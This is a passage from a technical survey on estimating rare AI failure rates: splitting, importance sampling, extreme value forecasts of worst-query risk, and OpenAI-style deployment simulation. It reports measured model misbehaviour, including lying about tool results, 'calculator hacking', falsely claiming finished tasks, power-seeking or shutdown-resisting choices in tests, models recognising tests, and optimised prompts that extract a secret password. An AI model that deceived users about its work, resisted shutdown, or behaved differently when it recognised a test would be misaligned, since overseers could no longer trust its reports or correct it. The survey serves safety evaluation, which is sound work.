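To estimate the factors, the tester runs 1,000 random tasks and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest of those scores becomes the first threshold. The tester then makes small random changes to the 100 tasks, accepting only changes that keep the score above the threshold, until there are 1,000 tasks again. The tester uses the 100 highest scores in this new group to set the next threshold in the same way, and repeats the process until a good share of the group are failures.

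With 1,000 independent samples, the estimate of a factor of 0.1 has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 · 1,000), or 0.009. Over five stages, the relative variances add up to 0.045, for a relative error of about 21%. The five stages take 5,000 samples, while plain sampling would need about 2.2 million for the same accuracy. The advantage grows as failures become rarer, because a tenfold lower rate adds only one stage. Nine stages can estimate a rate of 1 in a billion with 9,000 samples and a relative error of 28%.

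In practice, samples after the first stage are correlated. The 1,000 tasks in each later stage descend from only 100 survivors, and a task stays the same whenever the tester rejects a change to it, so many tasks are near copies of one another. In the extreme case where all ten tasks from each survivor are identical, a later stage gives only as much information as 100 independent samples, and the relative error of the five-stage estimate rises from 21% to 61%. Larger changes make the tasks more varied, but more of the changed tasks fall below the threshold and are rejected.

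Splitting can also miss failures when the score doesn't rise as tasks get closer to them. If the agent's score stays low for every folder name except one with a line break, the tester can't tell in the early stages which tasks to keep to reach that failure. The tester may then follow the disk-space failures through all five stages and never try a folder name with a line break.

### Splitting with access only to answers

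In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to ten openly available models and two commercial ones. Their program, RareTrap, needs only a model's answers. It estimates how often a model writes an answer of at least 20,000 word pieces or gets stuck repeating itself, both of which waste a lot of computing time.

RareTrap has to make small changes to a prompt, which is hard to do with ordinary text. It therefore draws 200 random numbers, and a fixed formula turns them into a string of 40 word pieces from another language model's vocabulary. The splitting procedure changes the prompt by changing these numbers.

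For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a high level of reasoning, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 word pieces. About a third of the last group reached 20,000. The estimate, which took 3,700 prompts, was therefore 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a higher rate, about 1.3%, at its top reasoning setting. The comparison also reflects a safety filter that blocked 73% of the random prompts meant for Claude.

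The choice of prompts strongly affected the results. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own word pieces, but to 0.93% of those built from the word pieces of a small Qwen model. With the Qwen prompts, the rates for eight openly available models ranged from 0.4% to 100%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, and don't claim to predict how often users will see such answers.

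The researchers checked RareTrap against plain sampling in four settings, with five runs in each, and the averages agreed within the margins of error. But 16 of the 40 tests on open models needed no splitting, because at least 10% of the first 200 prompts caused the failure. The smallest estimate in the study was about 2 in 10,000. The researchers claim accuracy only within the range they checked, so RareTrap's performance at 1 in 100,000 is still unknown.

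### Splitting partial answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that follows many answers to one prompt while the model is still writing them. The method periodically groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, copies some and drops others, and adjusts their weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

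Suppose a tester has 1,000 partial answers from the example agent, each with a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them, with a combined weight of 0.01, mention a folder outside the task. The tester replaces these 10 with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.01/500, and keeps 500 of the other 990 answers, which now share a weight of 0.99. The unaltered model then completes all 1,000. If 5 of the copies end in a deleted folder and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 5 · 0.01/500, or 1 in 10,000.

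Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, and that poor grouping only makes it less precise. Because all of the text comes from the original model, the tester can reuse the answers with a different definition of failure. An altered proposal model might never produce the failures that a new definition includes. The researchers formed the groups using the numbers that the model computes while writing, which can indicate early whether an answer will be unsafe. Reading these numbers requires access to the inside of the model.

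### Estimating without finding a failure

Every method described so far has to produce at least one failure. Sometimes that is impossible even though the probability is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. No known search can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the chance that a random input gives it is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

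An alternative, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, starts by running the model on ordinary inputs and recording the numbers it computes. The tester then fits a probability distribution to these numbers and calculates how much of it lies in the region that would produce the failure. The simplest version uses the margin between the model's score for the output it chooses and its score for the unwanted output. If this margin follows a bell curve with an average five standard deviations above zero, the model should choose the unwanted output about 3 times in 10 million.

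A more elaborate version splits the numbers in the model's last layer into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. The tester can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. A failure that needs an unusual value in both parts may appear among the combinations even if it never appeared in a run.

Wu and Hilton compared the two approaches on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or pieces of program code, with each word piece drawn independently. The rare event was the model outputting one particular word piece next. For each model and kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then selected up to 256 word pieces with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1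 in 100,000. Each method was allowed about 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

They scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is zero if q equals p. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. A squared error would hardly register either mistake, since all the probabilities are close to zero. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a method can't expect to improve its score by reporting anything other than its best estimate. Since many methods return zero, for which the loss is undefined, Wu and Hilton first fitted a correction to each method's results.

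| Average loss (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every word piece | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation from two independent parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each input position changed separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk through whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

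Importance sampling did better than extrapolation at every model size. The version of importance sampling that changes each position separately fell behind on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of word pieces. More runs improved the two-part extrapolation only up to a point, because the two parts are not really independent.

Even the best methods were imprecise, since a loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate nearly 4 times too low or 11 times too high. The tests were also far simpler than real use, with tiny models, meaningless inputs and failures of a single word piece. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising, partly because it could be useful in training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to training it on the failures the sampler found, which developers already do, while lowering an extrapolated estimate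 might also suppress failures that nobody has found.

### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

Another kind of extrapolation starts from real failures in a less safe model. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, the model Qwen3-8B had to write a line of code that compares two secret passwords. An ordinary comparison counts as a failure because the time it takes can reveal part of the secret. Extra training had made this failure rarer, but 2,000 samples typically contained no failures whether they came from the model before or after that training, so the improvement couldn't be detected. Measuring it by counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand samples.

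The researchers amplified the difference between the two versions' word probabilities, as a tester might when searching for new failures, but in the opposite direction, towards the less safe version. Doing this step by step produced a series of models that fail more and more often. Over part of the series, the logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly in a straight line, and the tester can follow the line back to the model that matters. An earlier method by Pernice and Aranguri measures the rate at several points and fits the line to them. ALE needs only one group of labelled samples, because the probabilities of the failed answers also show how fast the rate is changing at that point:

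log P(β) ≈ log P(α) + (β − α) · s

Here α is the position of the sampled model in the series, β is the position of the model of interest, and s is the slope.

In the password test, 124 of 1,024 samples failed at a point 5.5 steps away from the safer model. If each step back cuts the failure rate to a fifth, the estimated rate for the safer model is 0.121 · 0.2^5.5, or about 1 in 58,000. Extrapolating this far magnifies errors, so a 10% error in the slope of the log failure rate would change the estimate by a factor of 2.4. The method also fails if that slope changes between the two points.

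Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct measurements, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method used up to about 1,000 labelled samples and a larger unlabelled set to estimate rates as low as around 1 in 100,000. The comparison covers code with failures that a program can recognise, which is easier than judging whether free text is harmful. An error of a factor of three is also too large for many comparisons between versions, such as checking whether retraining has halved the example agent's failure rate.

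| Method | What the tester needs | What the probability covers | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | The model's internal numbers | Random strings of word pieces | 4.3 billion plain samples |
| Angell and colleagues | The model's internal numbers | Answers to one request | 10,000 plain samples per request |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | Answers only | Versions of one mathematics problem | A billion draws from stored answers |
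| Eshra and colleagues | Answers only | Artificial prompts | Plain sampling in four settings |
| Liu and colleagues | The model's internal numbers | Answers to one prompt | A proof of unbiasedness, and experiments on safety tasks |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Word probabilities from two versions of the model | Answers to given prompts | Direct measurement of 41 rates |

An outside tester who can see only a model's answers can use only the two methods that change the inputs. To estimate the probability of a rare answer to a fixed prompt without plain sampling, the tester needs the developer's cooperation or a model that anyone can download.

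### Which probability an estimate describes

Even a precise estimate of the elicitation probability e(x) for one prompt can be far from the failure rate in real use, which is the average of e(x) over all the prompts that users send.

Suppose 99% of the example agent's disk-space requests have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the other 1%, which use a particular phrase, have a probability of 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 10,000. A tester who picks one request at random and estimates its probability perfectly has a 99% chance of getting 1 in a million, which is a hundred times lower than the average. The effect of wording that Angell and colleagues measured makes such differences between requests likely. Sampling a few answers to each of many requests would estimate the average better than sampling many answers to one request.

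An artificial prompt distribution covers many prompts, but in proportions that the tester invented. In the mathematics templates, 2/7 comes up as often as any other fraction on the list. The true failure rate could be several times lower than the estimate if real problems rarely contain 2/7, or several times higher if they often do. Eshra and colleagues found that changing the source of the word pieces could change a rate by up to a factor of 100, with no change to the model.

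Reweighting can, in principle, convert the failure rate on artificial prompts into an estimate of the rate in real use. A tester might give the example agent 1,000 tasks, half of them with a line break in a folder name. If line breaks occur in 1 real task in 100,000, each failure on one of these tasks gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 1/50,000. If all 500 fail, adding their weights and dividing by the 1,000 tasks gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. But this depends on knowing how common line breaks are. If they actually occur in 1 task in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and a larger sample won't correct it.

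For free text, the tester can't compute the weights because nobody can calculate the probability that a user will send a particular prompt. Developers can draw prompts from recorded conversations, but failures that depend on rare inputs then take as many samples to find as they do with plain sampling. A developer could combine the two approaches by drawing real prompts at random and using an altered model to estimate e(x) for each. Angell and colleagues suggest something similar, a model of ordinary users' prompts, but leave it to future work.

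## Can a small test forecast the worst case at large scale?

When even one failure would be too many, the developer needs to know the worst-query risk, which is the chance that the most dangerous query users send will produce a harmful answer. Users may send 100,000 or 100 million queries, and a test of 1,000 will rarely include the most dangerous one. Jones and colleagues forecast its risk from the elicitation probabilities of the test queries, meaning each query's chance of producing a harmful answer. These probabilities distinguish a query with a 1 in 800 chance from one with a 1 in a trillion chance, even if both passed an ordinary test.

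### Extending a line through the highest scores

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score increases with the probability, from −2.6 at 1 in a million to 0.37 at one half. It has no upper or lower limit, so any score the method forecasts corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

Let S be the share of all queries that score above a given level, and let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for high scores, log S follows a straight line:

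log S = a · score + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The tester fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test, counting the highest of 1,000 as a score that about one query in 1,000 reaches. Setting S to 1/n then gives the forecast:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

(The formula printed in Jones and colleagues' paper has the sign of b reversed.)

Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has a score of −1.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 800, and the line through that point has a slope of −4. Then b is −14.5, and each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the forecast score by log(10)/4, or 0.58.

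| Number of queries, n | Score Q(n) | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.48 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | −1.90 | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | −1.32 | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | −0.75 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.17 | 30% |

If the tester took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the chance of seeing a failure would be only about 1 in 500. Yet the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that fails about one time in eight. The line also implies an average failure rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, so a test that took one answer to each of 100,000 queries would have a 70% chance of finding at least one failure.

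The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with language model training, where prediction error falls as a power of the computation used. Picking the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the worst query might fall as a power of n. This analogy is an intuition rather than a proof, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

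### Comparing forecasts with measurements

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and the base version of each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability that a model would output one fixed sentence containing key information, which they could calculate without sampling answers.

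Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value, and Jones and colleagues report 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error overall was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the rest must have averaged more than three. The method therefore usually gives a useful answer but is sometimes wrong by a factor of thousands.

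The researchers compared it with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold probability of a keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in up to 500,000 answers | 1.3 | 2.5 |

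The log-normal method underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The methods differ most in the second row, because a moderate error in how high the scores reach becomes a very large error in how many queries pass a threshold.

A separate experiment tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The model answered two-choice questions in which one choice was misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers want. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model what kind of assistant to be. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice on each question.

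The average error was 0.05 on the probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the small test has made the misaligned choice more likely than not. The advantage was much smaller in those cases, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues also caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely.

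Measuring the probability of one sentence misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query and counted those that contained a keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the small test was the worst of all gave an error of 0.47, a factor of 3. But the forecasts extended to at most 10,000 queries and covered only behaviours common enough to appear in a few hundred answers.

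In the worked example, by contrast, the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores means a failure probability of about 7 in a million, so a tester would need well over 100,000 answers to that query to see a few failures. Angell and colleagues need fewer answers because they use importance sampling to estimate such probabilities. They then apply extreme value theory to the estimates, and report accurate predictions of the average and worst-case harm on queries they had not tested.

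### Why the forecast tends to be too high

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast's error into several parts. One part comes from the random choice of test queries. With ten scores, this part makes the forecast too high on average, even if log S is perfectly straight.

The usual method plots the highest of 1,000 scores as if 1 query in 1,001 would score at least that high. The true share varies from test to test, and 1 in 1,001 is its correct average. But the line is fitted to the logarithm of the share, and the average logarithm corresponds to about 1 in 1,800, so the highest score is typically rarer than plotted. The tenth-highest score is hardly affected, since it is plotted at 1 in 100 and its average logarithm corresponds to about 1 in 105. Because the error is largest for the highest scores, the fitted line tends to rise too fast, and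 the forecast becomes less accurate the further the line is extended.

Suppose the table for the worked example gives the true values. By Schwarzer and Niekum's calculations, forecasts from many tests of 1,000 queries would average a score of about −0.22 for 100,000 queries, which corresponds to a probability of 29%. The true value is 12%. Jones and colleagues had noticed the same pattern when they used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack prompts. Their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so when they extrapolated further. Plotting the scores at slightly different positions can remove the average error, but forecasts will still vary from one test to another.

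Another part of the error depends on the shape of the model's tail. A straight line overshoots the highest scores if they level off and undershoots them if they rise faster than the line. An earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's paper reported overshooting when the score was the length of the answer to a real prompt, probably because lengths approached an upper limit.

### When the test misses a dangerous group

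The forecast can be far too low if the test contains no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of query. If that kind makes up a share ε of all use, the chance that a test of m queries misses it and n later queries include it is about

e^(−mε) · (1 − e^(−nε))

For the example agent's line-break fault, ε is 1 in 100,000. With a test of 1,000 tasks and a day of 1,000,000, this chance is 99%. All the test scores then come from folders with ordinary names. They may lie on a perfectly straight line and lead to a reassuring forecast, while about ten tasks a day are certain to fail. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better forecasting formula can't help if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

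A larger test helps once it is likely to include the dangerous group. For the line-break fault, that takes about as many tasks as the zero-failure test, which would probably find the fault anyway. A test that includes only one or two tasks from the dangerous group may also give an erratic forecast, because one very high score among the top ten can tilt the line.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found that forecasts on real prompts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. In one case, chosen to show a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

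A missed group or a tail that curves upwards could explain these results. The results differ from Jones and colleagues' findings, perhaps because the queries came from different sources. In Jones and colleagues' main tests, one model wrote all the queries for each substance from the same instruction, so they were probably more alike than prompts from thousands of real users.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

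Because the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to suit the forecast. At each training step, they randomly split a pool of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit a line to the highest scores in the test set and compare it with the highest scores in the deployment set. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

Σ wⱼ · (forecast scoreⱼ − actual scoreⱼ)²

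The sum covers the deployment scores that are too rare for the test set to represent, and wⱼ is each score's weight. An extra penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

A model could reduce this error by failing more often on the test inputs, which would raise the line. To discourage this, the researchers let training change an input's score only in the direction that makes failure less likely. They also draw a new split at every step, because training with a fixed split had raised the scores of only the inputs in the test set.

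They tried the method on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts ended in text that another program had optimised to extract the password. Test sets of 44 prompts seldom included one of these, while deployment sets of 891 usually did. On new passwords, training with the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the error shrank nearly eightfold. Two alternatives, training the model only to leak less and applying a correction formula to the forecast, each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. The method lowered the worst-case risk of a leak about as much as training only to leak less, and changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts far less.

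The other experiment used an agent that had to cross a small grid without stepping on traps. About 1 grid in 650 was full of traps. Forecastability training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent only to perform better did about as well. When the researchers added a correction formula to both methods, the error fell by a factor of 52 with forecastability training and 26 with performance training.

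These results provide little evidence about large commercial models. The deployment sets were only about 20 times as large as the test sets, and the largest language models that Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters. In an early trial of three runs at that size, the squared error fell by a factor of only about 1.4, partly because the original forecast was already more accurate.

The training pools also contained examples of the rare prompts and the grids full of traps. If the example agent's developer had examples of folder names with line breaks, they could train the agent to handle them correctly. Without such examples, forecastability training could not directly change how the agent treats those folders, and the forecast could still miss the fault.

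### Forecasting as use changes

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and all later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Past conversations or a small trial release can supply suitable queries, although the way people use the system may change afterwards. The forecasts also require the straight line to continue far beyond the scores in the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to 1 billion covers six orders of magnitude, and a billion queries could include many groups too rare to appear in any of their tests.

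The forecast also assumes that users don't adapt to the model's answers. An attacker who finds a wording that almost works will try variations on it rather than draw another query at random. The best of 100,000 such attempts could have a much higher elicitation probability than the one forecast for 100,000 independent queries.

Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, so that it is based on real queries and doesn't have to extrapolate as far. In the worked example, going from 1,000,000 queries to 2,000,000 raises the forecast probability only from 30% to 37%. The developer would have to keep estimating elicitation probabilities for live queries, and a new kind of query could still cause a failure before it had affected the forecast.

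## Do failure rates measured before release hold in real use?

The failure rate in real use can differ from the rate in tests for four reasons. Users may give the agent different tasks. Its tools and surroundings may also differ from those in the tests. The developer may update the system after testing. And the model may recognise a test and behave differently, or respond to a cue that was absent from the tests.

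Any of these could change the example agent's rate of 1 in 100,000. New customers might have ten times as many folders with line breaks in their names. A slow shared drive might return errors that the test computer never produced, and the agent might then retry the deletion on the wrong folder. An update might fix the occasional bad plan but introduce another fault. Or the agent might be careful only with folders whose names look like part of a test.

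### What evidence survives an update

Zhao distinguishes changes to the service, to its use and to the grading, because each invalidates a different part of the evidence. The service includes more than the model. A new system prompt, a new filter, different sampling settings or a different source of documents can also change the failure rate. Applied to the example agent, the distinction gives this table:

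| What changes | What the developer can keep | What the developer must gather again |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its system prompt | Records of the tasks users bring | The agent's answers and actions on those tasks |
| The tools or file system | Records of tasks, and tests that don't involve the changed tools | Runs with the new tools |
| The users or their tasks | Measured failure rates for each kind of task | The share of each kind, and tests of any new kinds |
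| The definition of failure or the grader | Stored answers and actions | New grades for them |

Changing the model requires the most retesting, because the old model's failure rate is only a guess at the new model's. Strictly, a zero-failure test has to start again, so if the example agent's developer retrains it every week, each version needs its own 300,000 tasks without a failure. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full tests and a full test after any material change, but hasn't tested a rule for deciding which changes are material.

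Before releasing a new model, a developer can test it on recorded requests that users sent to the previous one.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
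2. Have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for grading each kind, then count how often it occurs. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

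The method simulates only one answer per conversation, so it doesn't capture how users would adapt to the new model. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early trials.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about the results of tools. The data came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

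For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and froze new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, called Challenging Prompts, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests covered nine categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, 13 rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

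Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where no model had given an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so the tests predicted no direction. When Challenging Prompts did predict a direction, it was right 7 times out of 10. Only 4 of the 13 changes involved GPT-5.4, for which the forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

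A simpler method is to assume that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this method in 11 of 20 categories on the researchers' registered measure, and it was no better overall (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and choosing those categories afterwards favours any method that predicts change.

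The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and actual rates across three releases. Much of this correlation comes from the large differences between common and rare misbehaviours. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the actual rates of 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

The table shows some of the successes and failures, as rates per 100,000 answers.

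| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI could have used the forecast to anticipate a threefold rise in lying about tools. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was for a large fall, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

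OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. That is small enough for many release decisions, but the developer can't tell beforehand which forecast will be off by a factor of 21.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automated audit found the behaviour, so it would have been visible before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

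### Errors from the environment and from the prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users of the new model send different prompts. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Let F be the original forecast, R the rate in this second replay and A the actual rate. Then

F / A = (F / R) · (R / A)

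F and R use the same model and the same simulated environment, so F/R measures the effect of the older prompts. R and A describe GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own users, so R/A measures the effect of the environment. The two errors can partly cancel if one makes the estimate too high and the other makes it too low.

With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, flaws in the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model in the simulation and the software that ran it in ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this.

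The small prompt error is reassuring only for releases like these, where one chat model replaced a similar one. New tools or abilities could change people's requests much more. Even with the same model, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more over the weeks than between models. OpenAI changed system prompts during this time, so changes in users' requests may not explain all of that variation. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations.

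### Failures too rare for a replay

Replaying conversations has the same sampling limits as ordinary tests. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The example agent takes a damaging action in 1 in 100,000 tasks, which is only twice that rate. A replay of 200,000 tasks would contain two such actions on average, with a 14% chance of none. If the developer saw exactly two, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 830,000 to 1 in 28,000.

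Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling dangerous conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. This wouldn't help with failures from new abilities that users of the old model had no reason to try. OpenAI concludes that deployment simulation complements adversarial tests and targeted analysis of tail risks but can't replace them.

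### Agents with simulated tools

A chat model can answer an old message without affecting anything else, but an agent's actions can change the systems it works on. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. The original files may also have changed since the task was recorded.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model supply the results of the agent's commands. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent, and replayed them with GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5.4, which had done the original work. The model that simulated the tools had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. When a command needed nothing outside the copied code, the simulator could run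 it there and return the real result.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra help, and 49.5% when it had all of it, which is about what random guessing would give. But the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so the judge might have missed mistakes that GPT-5.4 tends to make.

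The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks and found that it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. This tests how closely the replay environment matches real use, but not whether the method can forecast a new agent's behaviour.

A simulator can also look realistic but get a small, important detail wrong. If it replaces a line break in a folder name with a space, the scene still looks realistic, but the example agent deletes the right folder instead of the wrong one. The replay then shows no failures on those tasks, however many the developer runs. The developer could check for this by replaying known failures to see whether they still occur.

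### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators can't normally see a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. They had OpenAI's newer models answer the conversations again and compared the results with private data on actual use.

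For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when made with WildChat and 1.75 when made with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. In a slightly larger set of models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate.

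Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for categories of misalignment rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to compare the model's private reasoning with its answer to the user.

The forecasts were much worse for six categories related to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors in these categories about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme errors may account for most of that difference, because the average error across all misalignment categories was much smaller. But two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contained little of the long work with tools that agents now do.

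In a separate comparison, the researchers had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to identify misaligned answers. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Anthropic's Petri, which uses invented scenarios designed to reveal serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll warn that common faults, such as making things up, may determine both rankings. If so, ranking well on either would be weak evidence that a model has few rare and serious failures.

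### Tests that models recognise

Replayed conversations also look more like ordinary use than most tests do. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test, and by using other monitors to check the original model's reasoning for signs that it knew it was being tested. The tests for scheming check whether a model secretly works against its developer's wishes, and those for reward hacking check whether it cheats to get a better score.

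| Share of conversations | Real use | Replayed | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning discusses oversight or scoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

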